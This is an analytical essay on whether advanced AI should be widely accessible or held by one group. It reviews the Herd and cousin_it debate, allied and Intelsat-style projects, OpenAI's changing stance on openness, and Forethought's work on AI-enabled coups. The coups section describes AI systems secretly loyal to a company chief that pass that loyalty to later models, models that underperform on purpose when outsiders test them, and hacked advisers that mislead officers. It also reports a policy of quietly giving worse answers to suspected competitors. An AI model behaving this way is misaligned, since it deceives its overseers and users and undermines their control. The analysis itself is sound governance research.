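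Another difficulty is that a person has to win control of superintelligence before gaining the security that is supposed to improve them. Herd guesses that less than 1 percent of people are malevolent, but he accepts that they hold more than their share of powerful positions, and that competition favours bad people and makes them worse. He therefore thinks it would make sense to put a lot of effort into the 2028 US presidential election. The improvement he hopes for would have to undo any harm that competing for control had done to the winner.

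### An adviser that never objects

Much of Herd's optimism depends on the AI telling the ruler the truth. cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept such an AI. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and he points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. A ruler with a flattering AI could drift into a private world where other people seem less and less real.

Herd admits that current AI is highly sycophantic. He expects this to fade, because an AI that can't separate truth from imagination would be bad at strategy and invention. A ruler who wanted flattery would then have to ask for it, and Herd thinks the ruler would find it hard to forget having asked.

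This shows that a superintelligence would know the truth, but not that it would tell its owner. An instruction such as "be brief and constructive" might be enough to make it withhold the truth, even if the owner never asked for lies. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders collect sycophants and that people avoid those who raise painful questions, so a ruler might openly ask the AI for flattery. That removes much of the protection, at least in the early years, when a ruler's mistakes could do the most damage.

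### Good intentions and comfortable rulers

A ruler who sincerely wants to help may be dangerous too. cousin_it imagines one who puts gay people through conversion therapy, or one who tries to create a New Soviet Man, the selfless citizen promised by communist propaganda. Both rulers could mean well, so Herd's premise about goodwill offers little protection against them. Herd replies that basically good people would probably allow free speech, because controlling thought is so obviously evil, and that a ruler who hears criticism for centuries is likely to change their mind. He accepts that a ruler could erase whole cultures, which he calls bad but better than extinction.

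The argument depends heavily on the phrase "obviously evil", but many sincere believers have thought it kind to control what others think. One commenter compared Herd's confidence about where reflection leads to that of a Christian who can't imagine a person never trying to worship God.

The same commenter doubted that comfort would produce moral growth. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and only after distractions have stopped working, but a superintelligence could supply distractions that never do. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old ruler who gets whatever they ask for and matures only if they ask to. Adults with unlimited power might not do much better. Even if there were some chance each day that the ruler would ask to become wiser, they might first ask for a different change to their mind that made them permanently lose interest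 in wisdom.

Herd answered that a good outcome doesn't require anyone's values to change. The ruler's concern for people only has to slightly outweigh any desire to see them suffer, and the ruler then has to tell the AI to make their lives better. This argument is simpler than the one in his essay and fits badly with it. The essay mainly argues that a ruler's starting values probably won't determine the long-term outcome, because reflection will improve them. If reflection doesn't improve them, the outcome depends almost entirely on the starting values, and the case for secure power depends on who happens to win it.

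Another commenter accused Herd of arguing that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter said that evil people include those who would hurt others for a small gain, not only those who would accept a loss to do it, and that good people refuse even when they are tempted. Herd replied that this missed his point because a ruler with superintelligence would have no profit left to make. But the ruler might still want admiration. Someone else observed that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed, and suggested that good results are the easiest way to be popular. He added that a ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire the ruler, and that this needn't be very harmful in itself. The victims would say they approved, but many people would regard this as one of the worst things a ruler could do.

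### A single allied project

Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because combining several people's wishes dilutes the cruelty of any one of them. He thinks a group that takes direction from a democratic process would be better still. Supporters of a single allied project want something close to this, although their case doesn't depend on power making anyone kinder.

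Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies build the most advanced AI together. They would start with one jointly funded computing cluster, protected by American security agencies and probably located in the United States. If this pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private companies could buy the chips later and would be legally free to train rival models, but they would always be a generation behind. The public could use the project's models through a hosted service or through licensed companies in each member country.

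Belfield ranks this plan on seven qualities against a project run by private companies and one run by a single government.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Allies | One government | Companies |
| Careful testing before use | Allies | One government | Companies |
| Little harmful racing | Allies | Companies | One government |
| Low risk of war | Allies | Companies | One government |
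| Hard for its owner to misuse | Allies | Companies | One government |
| Secure against theft | One government | Allies | Companies |
| Likely to happen at all | Companies | One government | Allies |

Belfield left universal access out of the comparison because training runs were expected to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, more than start-ups, universities and open-source groups could afford. The ranking is therefore an argument for one kind of concentrated control over two others. The placings are Belfield's judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

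Including allies would bring in money and supplies. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies control essential steps in making advanced chips, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and several allies have plenty of electricity. Including them would also make it harder for one government to keep secrets. The US government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president, but an alliance spending hundreds of billions of dollars would have to explain itself to several parliaments and to its investors. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since one leader couldn't easily plan one without the others noticing. Belfield expects a joint project to have a clear lead, and so less reason to hurry.

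Belfield makes substantial concessions. Belfield thinks that Washington would probably make the final decisions, though allies would be entitled to be consulted and free to leave. Their freedom to leave is a real check while the project needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but it would be a much weaker one once the project had an AI that could design replacements. More members also mean more opportunities for spies, and Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project. The closest precedent for the structure, the programme to build the F-35 fighter jet, is notorious for delays and overspending. Above all, the plan would reduce the number of leading Western projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, which Belfield acknowledges would further concentrate power.

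Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a de facto world government if AI speeds up its own development enough. The research group's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore proposes a project designed to make it difficult for any one country to take over. It is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

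The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

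Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. One method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and the key, but five could learn nothing about the key.

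The encryption would protect a stored model better than a running one, since processors normally need the weights in usable form. A government that seized the data centres in its own territory might therefore be able to use the model without its partners' points. The kill switches are meant for that case, but Forethought suspects that the United States wouldn't accept them. A milder version would let each founder own some of the processors and destroy only those.

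Supporters of a central project appear to take the danger of a takeover from within seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed response plans for internal power grabs, stolen weights and threats of military action. Forethought's support is tentative. *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of its Intelsat proposal, notes that the author has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

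Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls the question very unclear but guesses that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to expose each other's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to sell the public their best models. A single project could promise outside scrutiny and generous access, but it could abandon those policies without losing customers to a rival. Forethought had not seen a plan with checks strong enough to restrain such a project once it became very powerful.

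## The case for ranking universal access above control by one group

Most people who rank universal access above control by one group still think universal access to advanced AI would be dangerous. They think control by one group would be worse because nobody could stop that group if it went wrong. OpenAI made the best-known early version of this argument. It now owns some of the strongest AI in the world and keeps its best models closed.

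### Many AIs or few

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as broadly and evenly as possible. The original press release, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), used the more cautious phrase "as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted a day later. The word "safely" no longer appears in that sentence on OpenAI's page, but most of the later argument is about how much that condition should rule out.

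Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, relays an account of a dinner where the founders discussed whether a few AI systems run by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would keep each other in check, much as people work together to stop a criminal.

The main argument for universal access is still the one Sam Altman gave when he and Elon Musk were co-chairs of OpenAI. The journalist Steven Levy had objected to them that Dr. Evil could use their AI too. Altman answered that most people are good and can contain the bad ones together, so a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional villain. But if there were only one AI, vastly stronger than anything else, nothing could counteract it after it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

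The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the interview and replies to it in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagines people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. A small mistake in building one blows up half the planet. Within a week, somebody in each hemisphere makes that mistake, and the whole planet is destroyed.

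Alexander thought the main danger was carelessness. A careful developer, Dr. Good, might work out how to build a superintelligence and then spend years testing the design. If Dr. Good has published everything, Dr. Amoral can download the design and run it at once, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon a superintelligence is running. Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he doubted that either condition would hold.

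He also doubted that a tyrant was likely. If a company's AI grew slowly, the government would notice and step in long before the company could defeat it. If the AI grew too fast for that, probably nobody would control it, and if somebody could, it would be foolish to give the research to someone malicious. This argument works fairly well against the worry that a company will overthrow the government. It is much weaker against the worry that a government will use AI on its own citizens, because the argument relies on the government to step in.

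Hibbard's (2016) *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* challenged one of Alexander's assumptions by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. If only a huge data centre can train such a system, Dr. Amoral can't build one from a downloaded recipe. Alexander now largely agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, which would have let anyone with an open model become a leading lab. Instead, people can currently use an open model but can't do much to improve on it. He finds this less frightening and is neutral about open weights for now, though he doubts they can last.

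### How OpenAI's practice changed

OpenAI's leaders had private doubts about openness almost from the start. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival lab DeepMind sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces the exchange, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

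OpenAI (2024) later published the same lines as evidence that Musk knew the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The company also said that by early 2017 its founders had realised they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The enormous cost of training makes Alexander's old worry less pressing, but it also pushed OpenAI towards becoming the sort of company its founders had worried about.

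Even giving a model away can be a way to limit competition. Willison (2026) reproduces an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, and to do so before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

In 2025 Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening up its models. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released two new open-weight models but kept the methods behind its most advanced models secret. In July 2026 OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and many others in signing Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and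 that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers have. They concede that nobody controls weights once they are released, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. Nvidia, for example, does well when many firms train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Such self-interest is a reason to discount the number of signatures, though it doesn't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

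OpenAI still makes its founding claim. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, offers two possible futures and prefers the second: a handful of companies control superintelligence, or people hold power in a decentralised way. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, call the decentralised future safer and want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In 2015 the counterweight was a large number of independent AIs, but now it seems to be a large number of people using OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman leaves out the possibility of many competing providers, so OpenAI can stay at the centre while talking about decentralisation.

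### cousin_it's argument

In the 2026 debate with Herd, cousin_it defends something closer to the original idea, in which many people own many AIs. cousin_it argues that people with unaccountable power usually abuse it, that spreading power to those it affects has usually helped, and that small attackers can be contained because everyone else's technology advances too. However, cousin_it would prefer AI that followed human morality instead of any one person's orders.

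The historical evidence that a group in control would abuse its power comes mostly from cases that Herd disputes, such as Leopold II in the Congo. Herd hopes that security would make rulers kinder, but cousin_it argues that people can be no better by nature than history shows them to be. Rich countries could already prevent a lot of homelessness at little cost to the people in charge, but they don't do it.

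Several rulers might be worse than one. If they compete, they can't use what they spend on ordinary people to win, so cousin_it expects the rulers who care least about ordinary people to prevail. Herd replied that the competition would probably be short, and that the rulers would still have plenty to spare. cousin_it thinks rivals can use up any amount of wealth competing, and that any who refuse to compete get taken over.

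The worry that competition would make five rulers ruthless is serious, but under universal access, competition could do the same to five million owners of advanced AI. Ordinary people would be among those owners, though, so they would have something to bargain with. Whether they would have enough depends on how much more AI the richest owners could run.

### Famine and self-rule in India

India is cousin_it's evidence that spreading power helps. Famines killed many millions there under British rule, and cousin_it says they stopped at once with independence and never returned.

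The worst famines of the later colonial period came in the late 1870s and the late 1890s. Between about 1910 and 1943 India had no famine on that scale, and self-rule can't explain this because Britain still ruled the country. Railways moved grain more easily by then, and officials had written famine codes that set out when to begin relief. Britain's record is still terrible. In 1943, four years before independence, two to three million people died in the Bengal famine.

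The economist Amartya Sen made a more careful version of the claim in *Development as Freedom* (1999), arguing that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, but elected ones have to face voters, and a free press tells them early that people are starving. Sen's favourite contrast is with China, where tens of millions died between 1958 and 1961 while officials sent false harvest figures to their superiors. China was independent too, so Sen attributes the difference to whether the government had to answer to anyone.

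Sen's two mechanisms apply to Herd's hopes for a ruler with a truthful superintelligence. Such a ruler would have better information than any newspaper could provide, but wouldn't need anyone's vote, so their only incentive to act on bad news would be their own conscience.

Critics think Sen claimed too much. The political scientist Olivier Rubin argued in 2009 that Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 all had famines under elected governments. One can answer that few people died in Bihar, or that Malawi and Niger were weak democracies, but if every counterexample is dismissed this way, no evidence could refute the claim. A drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s also seems to have caused tens of thousands of extra deaths, despite a large relief effort.

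Sen himself, writing with Jean Drèze, pointed out a bigger limit. In the decades after independence, India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that about every eight years, the extra deaths outnumbered those from China's great famine. Voters and journalists seem good at preventing conspicuous disasters and much worse at preventing the everyday deaths that attract little attention.

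Accountable governments are less likely to let people starve en masse, but this weaker claim isn't quite the one cousin_it needs. Independence gave Indians a say over a powerful government, through ballots and newspapers, but it didn't give each of them a share of the army. The AI equivalent would be a vote on how a single project runs, so a supporter of an allied project could cite India too. The example is strong evidence against an unaccountable owner but only weak evidence for giving everyone advanced AI.

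### Does freedom depend on being able to fight back?

In reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a reader argues that people keep their vote only as long as they could cause trouble if they lost it. The reader says powerful people exploited the masses freely until firearms let a peasant shoot a knight, and that democracy followed from this. Being economically useful isn't enough to keep the vote, the reader adds, because a slave can mine diamonds and still be a slave. The reader welcomes cheap weapons that favour attackers, provided that small groups can hurt the strongest powers but never defeat them.

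Felix, who wrote the original piece, doubts this history. China had gunpowder from the ninth century and stayed a monarchy for another thousand years. Peasant rebels there sometimes won, including the founder of the Ming dynasty, but the result was a new emperor. Canada and much of Europe have fewer guns than the United States and are arguably more stable democracies. Felix thinks democracy won because the industrial revolution made ordinary workers much more valuable.

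Felix seems to be right about the past, but his explanation counts against concentrated control. If workers are protected by their economic value, they could lose that protection, because advanced AI could do most of what they do. A group that controlled the AI would not need their labour or their consent. Wide ownership of capable AI would at least give people something to live on and trade with, even if nobody used it to threaten anyone.

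### Why small attackers might stay small

cousin_it's last premise is that ordinary owners of AI couldn't destroy the world. Being able to threaten everyone is a moving target, because everyone else has better technology too. Someone makes a virus in a basement, and someone else's AI finds a cure in another basement. A police drone shoots down an assassin's drone, and the National Security Agency's AI stops a cyberattack. Bigger weapons, such as nuclear bombs, are easier for a powerful state to detect.

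Herd's side believes that the means of mass killing are getting cheaper over the long term. cousin_it disagrees, arguing that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons and that powerful actors could always kill on a huge scale, as the Mongols and the European colonisers did. Somebody might still invent a machine that threatens the whole world from a basement, but cousin_it thinks that is far less certain than abuse by an all-powerful ruler.

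Much of this defence comes from the authorities. The police and the NSA stop two of the three smaller attacks, and a big state with a big AI deals with the nuclear bombs. cousin_it expects ordinary people to use their own AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance. This scenario therefore needs a government strong enough to stop any attacker, but not so strong that it can do whatever it likes to everyone else. Modern democracies roughly fit that description, but nobody knows whether any arrangement of advanced AI would.

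After debating cousin_it, Herd remarked that they had mostly been making separate points. cousin_it was saying that elites shouldn't control AI that transforms the world, and Herd was saying that not everyone should have AI capable of taking over the world. Those positions are compatible, and Herd wasn't even sure they disagreed about how powerful AI should get before the public loses access to it.

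### Barak, Konwinski and Buterin

Three better-known opponents of concentrated control also stop well short of open weights for everything.

In *All Watched Over*, Barak argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He attributes the United States' 250-year survival to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. He doubts that a central authority would ever lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions so often end in authoritarian rule. He therefore thinks people have to build the distribution of power into AI from the beginning.

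Barak wants developers to invest in safeguards and to test how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work. He also worries that America is falling behind on open weights. These concerns are in some tension because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, anyone who downloads a model trained not to hack can retrain it to hack. Barak doesn't say which models are too dangerous to release, and his principle doesn't settle the question, since five competing companies with closed models would also prevent a monopoly.

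Konwinski starts with science, and his example of what goes wrong is an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its own to make. He also argues that secrecy is bad for safety, since aviation and medicine became safer because outsiders could find and report mistakes.

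Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and he rejects the idea of openness regardless of the danger. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to the best models. The commons would end the companies' control over research and put many more people in a position to notice an abuse. He admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest labs' budgets. Most of the public would still not have the model weights or a vote.

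Buterin proposes changing which technologies get built first. His programme, d/acc (the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised"), would speed up work on technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, encryption and more secure software. If this worked, wide access to AI would become less dangerous, and people would be less tempted to hand control to one group.

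Buterin is not sure that a world of many AIs would stay balanced. Ethereum's developers tried to keep any single program from running most of their network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin stresses that this took deliberate effort and wouldn't have happened through the market alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he went further and suggested that governments could build in the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency, which would severely limit what people could run.

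Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises the writer Alex Chalmers's view that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets limits and allows intervention when something goes wrong. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between ten thousand and a million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-ideal future, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out unfairness and the risk of coups, and accounting for them would probably raise the number. Someone who accepts the estimate should reject control by a small group, but needn't want everyone to have equal power.

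### What the ranking requires

Everyone in this dispute is weighing the same two dangers, catastrophe and lasting tyranny. Let *u* be the chance of catastrophe under universal access and *k* the chance under concentrated control. Let *d* be the chance that universal access ends in lasting tyranny and *c* the chance that concentrated control does. Finally, let *t* be how bad such a tyranny is compared with catastrophe, so that 0.6 means 60 percent as bad. If every other outcome counts as zero, universal access is better when

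*u* + *d* × *t* < *k* + *c* × *t*

or, rearranged,

*u* < *k* + (*c* − *d*) × *t*

The right-hand side is the highest risk of catastrophe that a supporter of universal access can accept. It equals the risk of catastrophe under one group's control, plus the extra risk worth accepting to avoid tyranny.

The numbers in this table are illustrations. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Case | *k* | *c* | *d* | *t* | Universal access is better if *u* is below |
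|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group is likely to become a tyranny | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 23% |
| The same, but tyranny is much less bad than catastrophe | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.1 | 8% |
| The same as the top row, but everyone depends on a service that its owner can cut off | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.6 | 8% |
| One group would probably rule well | 5% | 5% | 20% | 1 | It cannot win |

In the top row, concentrated control scores 35 percent (5 percent plus 0.6 times 50 percent). Tyranny adds 12 percentage points to the score for universal access, so universal access scores lower as long as its chance of catastrophe is below 23 percent. A person with these views could prefer giving everyone advanced AI even if they thought it had a one in five chance of killing most of humanity.

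In the bottom row, concentrated control scores only 10 percent, while the risk of tyranny under universal access is 20 percent, so universal access ranks lower even if it never causes a catastrophe. Tyranny could be more likely when everyone has AI because the most ruthless owner might win a scramble for power, or frightened people might accept total surveillance to stop attacks. Somebody who shares Herd's confidence in secure rulers would pick numbers like these.

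Much of the disagreement about *t* is moral. Alexander wrote in 2015 that even Google taking over the world didn't weigh on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race. That makes *t* very small, so universal access has to be almost as safe as concentrated control to rank above it. People who see permanent tyranny as billions of ruined lives with no hope of escape will choose a much higher figure. It can go above 1 if the ruler is cruel enough that the victims would be better off dead.

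The hosted-service row is the awkward one for OpenAI. The owner can refuse dangerous requests, which lowers *u*, but can also cut everyone off, which moves *d* up towards *c*. If *d* equalled *c*, the allowance for tyranny would disappear and *u* would have to be lower than *k*. People who hold the weights and have the hardware to run them are much better protected from tyranny but face a higher *u*.

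cousin_it may well be right that abuse by rulers is more certain than someone causing an apocalypse from a basement, but an uncertain risk can still be large. Suppose there is an even chance that weapons will favour attackers, and that *u* in the formula is 60 percent if they do and 2 percent if they don't. The average is 31 percent, which is too high to rank universal access first even in the top row. Ranking it first therefore requires fair confidence that defenders will cope.

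The formula leaves out some things, such as tyrannies that collapse after fifty years and the benefits of wide access when nothing terrible happens. Any risk that is equally large under both regimes cancels out, and the risk of disobedient AI might be one of these.

### Why stronger AI could reverse the ranking

All of these numbers change as AI improves. A good spreadsheet assistant wouldn't enable a company with a monopoly on it to rule a country, or a member of the public to end the world. When both dangers are that small, the ordinary advantages of wide access, such as lower prices and independent research, make it the better choice.

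More capable AI probably raises both *c* and *u*, but not necessarily at the same rate. Once a group can defeat all of its rivals, making its AI ten times better hardly changes the chance that it becomes a tyranny. But the chance of catastrophe under universal access can keep rising, because it depends on the most dangerous of a great many users. In the earlier illustration with 1,200 would-be mass murderers, each attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which made the chance of catastrophe 11 percent, well below the 23 percent limit in the top row. A fairly small increase in what a lone attacker can do would raise each attack's chance of success to about 1 in 4,600, at which point the risk reaches the limit and the ranking reverses.

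cousin_it would say that defences improve as well, so each attack's chance of success might stay level or fall. In that case *u* doesn't rise and there is no reversal, or there could even be one in the other direction, if better AI mainly helps rulers. Felix's objection still applies, though: defenders would have to keep up with every weapon that could end civilisation.

Stronger AI could also bring back Alexander's original objection. He became less worried about open weights because people who download a model can't use it to become a leading lab. That might stop being true if the model can do AI research itself and finds ways to train its successor with much less computing power, because anyone with a copy could then be the Dr. Amoral he worried about.

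Several people who favour wide access already allow for a change of this kind. Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI. Altman can imagine periods in which OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Deciding when to make the change is hard. Nobody can recall open weights, so anyone who wants them only up to some level of danger has to recognise the last safe model before releasing the next one.

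## How one group could turn exclusive access into lasting rule

Whether universal access is better than concentrated control depends heavily on *c*, the chance that control by one group ends in lasting tyranny. Tyrants have always been limited by the fact that nobody can rule a country alone. A dictator needs soldiers to shoot, officials to process arrests and workers to keep power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow to take power, but commanders of elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

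In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean AI that outdoes the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots. If such an AI needed no more computation than a human brain, they calculate that one project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, and whoever directed them would need very little help from anyone else.

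### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The simplest danger is that leaders replace people with AIs that obey them personally. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. A good rule would be hard to write, because heads of state do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what the law is. The rule would also have to stop robots from helping with a coup without making them refuse orders so readily that they are useless in a war.

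An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The chief executive of an AI company would have the best opportunity to create one. If AIs did most of the company's research, the chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors. Some of those successors might eventually design or run military systems, and the army's inspectors would then be looking for a flaw introduced several model generations earlier.

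In 2025, attempts to hide a loyalty in an AI were basic and easy to discover, and they took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AIs do that work and most of the colleagues have gone, it becomes easier to do and less likely to be noticed. Detection methods should also improve, but an auditor whose AI is much weaker than the company's may still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

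The remaining danger is that a few people keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. Training costs keep rising, so fewer companies can compete, and a government might merge those that are left for security reasons. When Forethought published its analysis, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Access could also narrow inside each company. Managers would have good safety reasons to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, but the chief executive or the president might demand an exemption.

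Each danger makes the others worse. A president with exclusive use of the best AI strategic adviser could ask it how to get the army to accept AIs loyal to the president personally. A model secretly loyal to its owner could perform badly on purpose when outsiders test it, so that only the owner knows how capable it is.

### Routes to power

Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, although hardly any took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who controlled robot soldiers wouldn't need to win anyone over. Someone outside the chain of command could also take control of the robots, through a loyalty secretly built into them or by hacking them. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the army's systems, because those systems would tend to share weaknesses.

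The plotters would need to control only part of the army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because everyone else believed it had already succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI for advice, and the plotters hack it to tell all those officers at once that resistance is pointless.

A company could also build its own army. Today this takes years and thousands of people, some of whom would reveal the plan. Forethought imagines a company that has automated its workforce, earned trillions of dollars and filled its factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of small drones and uses them against officials and generals. This seems the hardest route, because a government would have to let one company build an enormous industrial base, fail to inspect it and keep no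 comparable forces of its own.

An elected leader could take power much more gradually, and without any robots. Exclusive access to superhuman political strategists and lawyers could help the leader win elections, find gaps in the constitution and pick opponents to prosecute. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they don't have the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them read, inspect and prosecute more under existing laws. If AIs replaced civil servants, fewer people could leak a document or refuse an order, which matters most in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain the government. This route seems the most likely of the three because it needs the least advanced AI and most of its steps look like ordinary politics.

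### Why Forethought recommends sharing capabilities

Forethought thinks that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same AI capabilities, because others could resist. It therefore recommends that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent parties. A parliament with equally capable AI could spot a legal loophole that the president's lawyers planned to use. Auditors with comparable AI would have a better chance of discovering that a system was secretly loyal to someone. An army that bought its AI from several companies wouldn't depend on any one of them.

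Forethought recommends different access for each capability. Ideally, it would give the public general reasoning and strategic advice. If that proved too dangerous, many people should still have them, including company staff, auditors, ministers and legislators. It wants strong hacking abilities used first to secure critical systems, with several people watching, and governments to oversee weapons research closely. These recommendations fall well short of open weights for everything, but they add to Forethought's doubts about a single central project.

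A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists. A chief executive who would never spend ten years planning a coup might still attempt one after finding that every AI at the company obeyed them. Safeguards that prevent such opportunities could stop most attempts, even if they wouldn't stop a patient conspirator.

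### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar worries about coups too, but she gives more weight than Davidson does to wealth and information. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she points out that workers replaced by AI would lose the power to strike as well as their wages. Today a government can imprison workers, but it can't easily use their skills without their cooperation.

Money would also buy more than it does now. A billionaire who wants a hundred thousand engineers has to find, persuade and organise them, and large organisations become inefficient. With AI, the billionaire could buy processors and run more copies of the AI. Those copies could earn money to buy more processors, so people who started out rich would gain the most.

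In the extreme case, one country or company could outgrow everyone else until it produced 99 percent of world output. By a rough calculation, a country that starts with a quarter of world output would reach that share in about 25 years if it grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and rivals would have to fail throughout those 25 years to copy the country's technology or cut off its supplies.

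A government might also stop depending on its citizens. Some states that live on oil revenue treat their people badly, partly because they don't need tax revenue from them. If nearly all public revenue came from AI companies, other governments could end up in the same position.

Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AIs from big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe, including about whether AIs should have rights.

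She expects some redistribution, so the voters needn't be poor. But they would depend on the state's good intentions, and they couldn't threaten to strike if those intentions changed. The usual hope is that people would notice what was happening and organise against it, which would be harder if events moved too fast to follow or if those in charge used AI to confuse and distract the public.

### Why such rule might last

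Insiders have usually been a greater threat to dictators than the public has. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked at 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could dismiss the insiders, including the allies who had helped in the coup.

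If the ruler's country were far ahead in AI, other countries might be unable to intervene. The ruler's death wouldn't necessarily end the regime either, because the ruler could instruct AIs to keep pursuing the same goals indefinitely. A seizure of power could therefore lead to lock-in, a distribution of power that nobody can undo.

Lock-in doesn't require a regime to be completely safe. If it has a chance *h* of falling in any year, the chance that it is still in power after *n* years is

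(1 − *h*)ⁿ

A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has even odds of ending within 14 years. If loyal AIs cut that chance to 0.1 percent, it would take almost 700 years to reach even odds. These rates are illustrations, and the real one would probably change over time. A regime might be most vulnerable at the start, before it had automated much.

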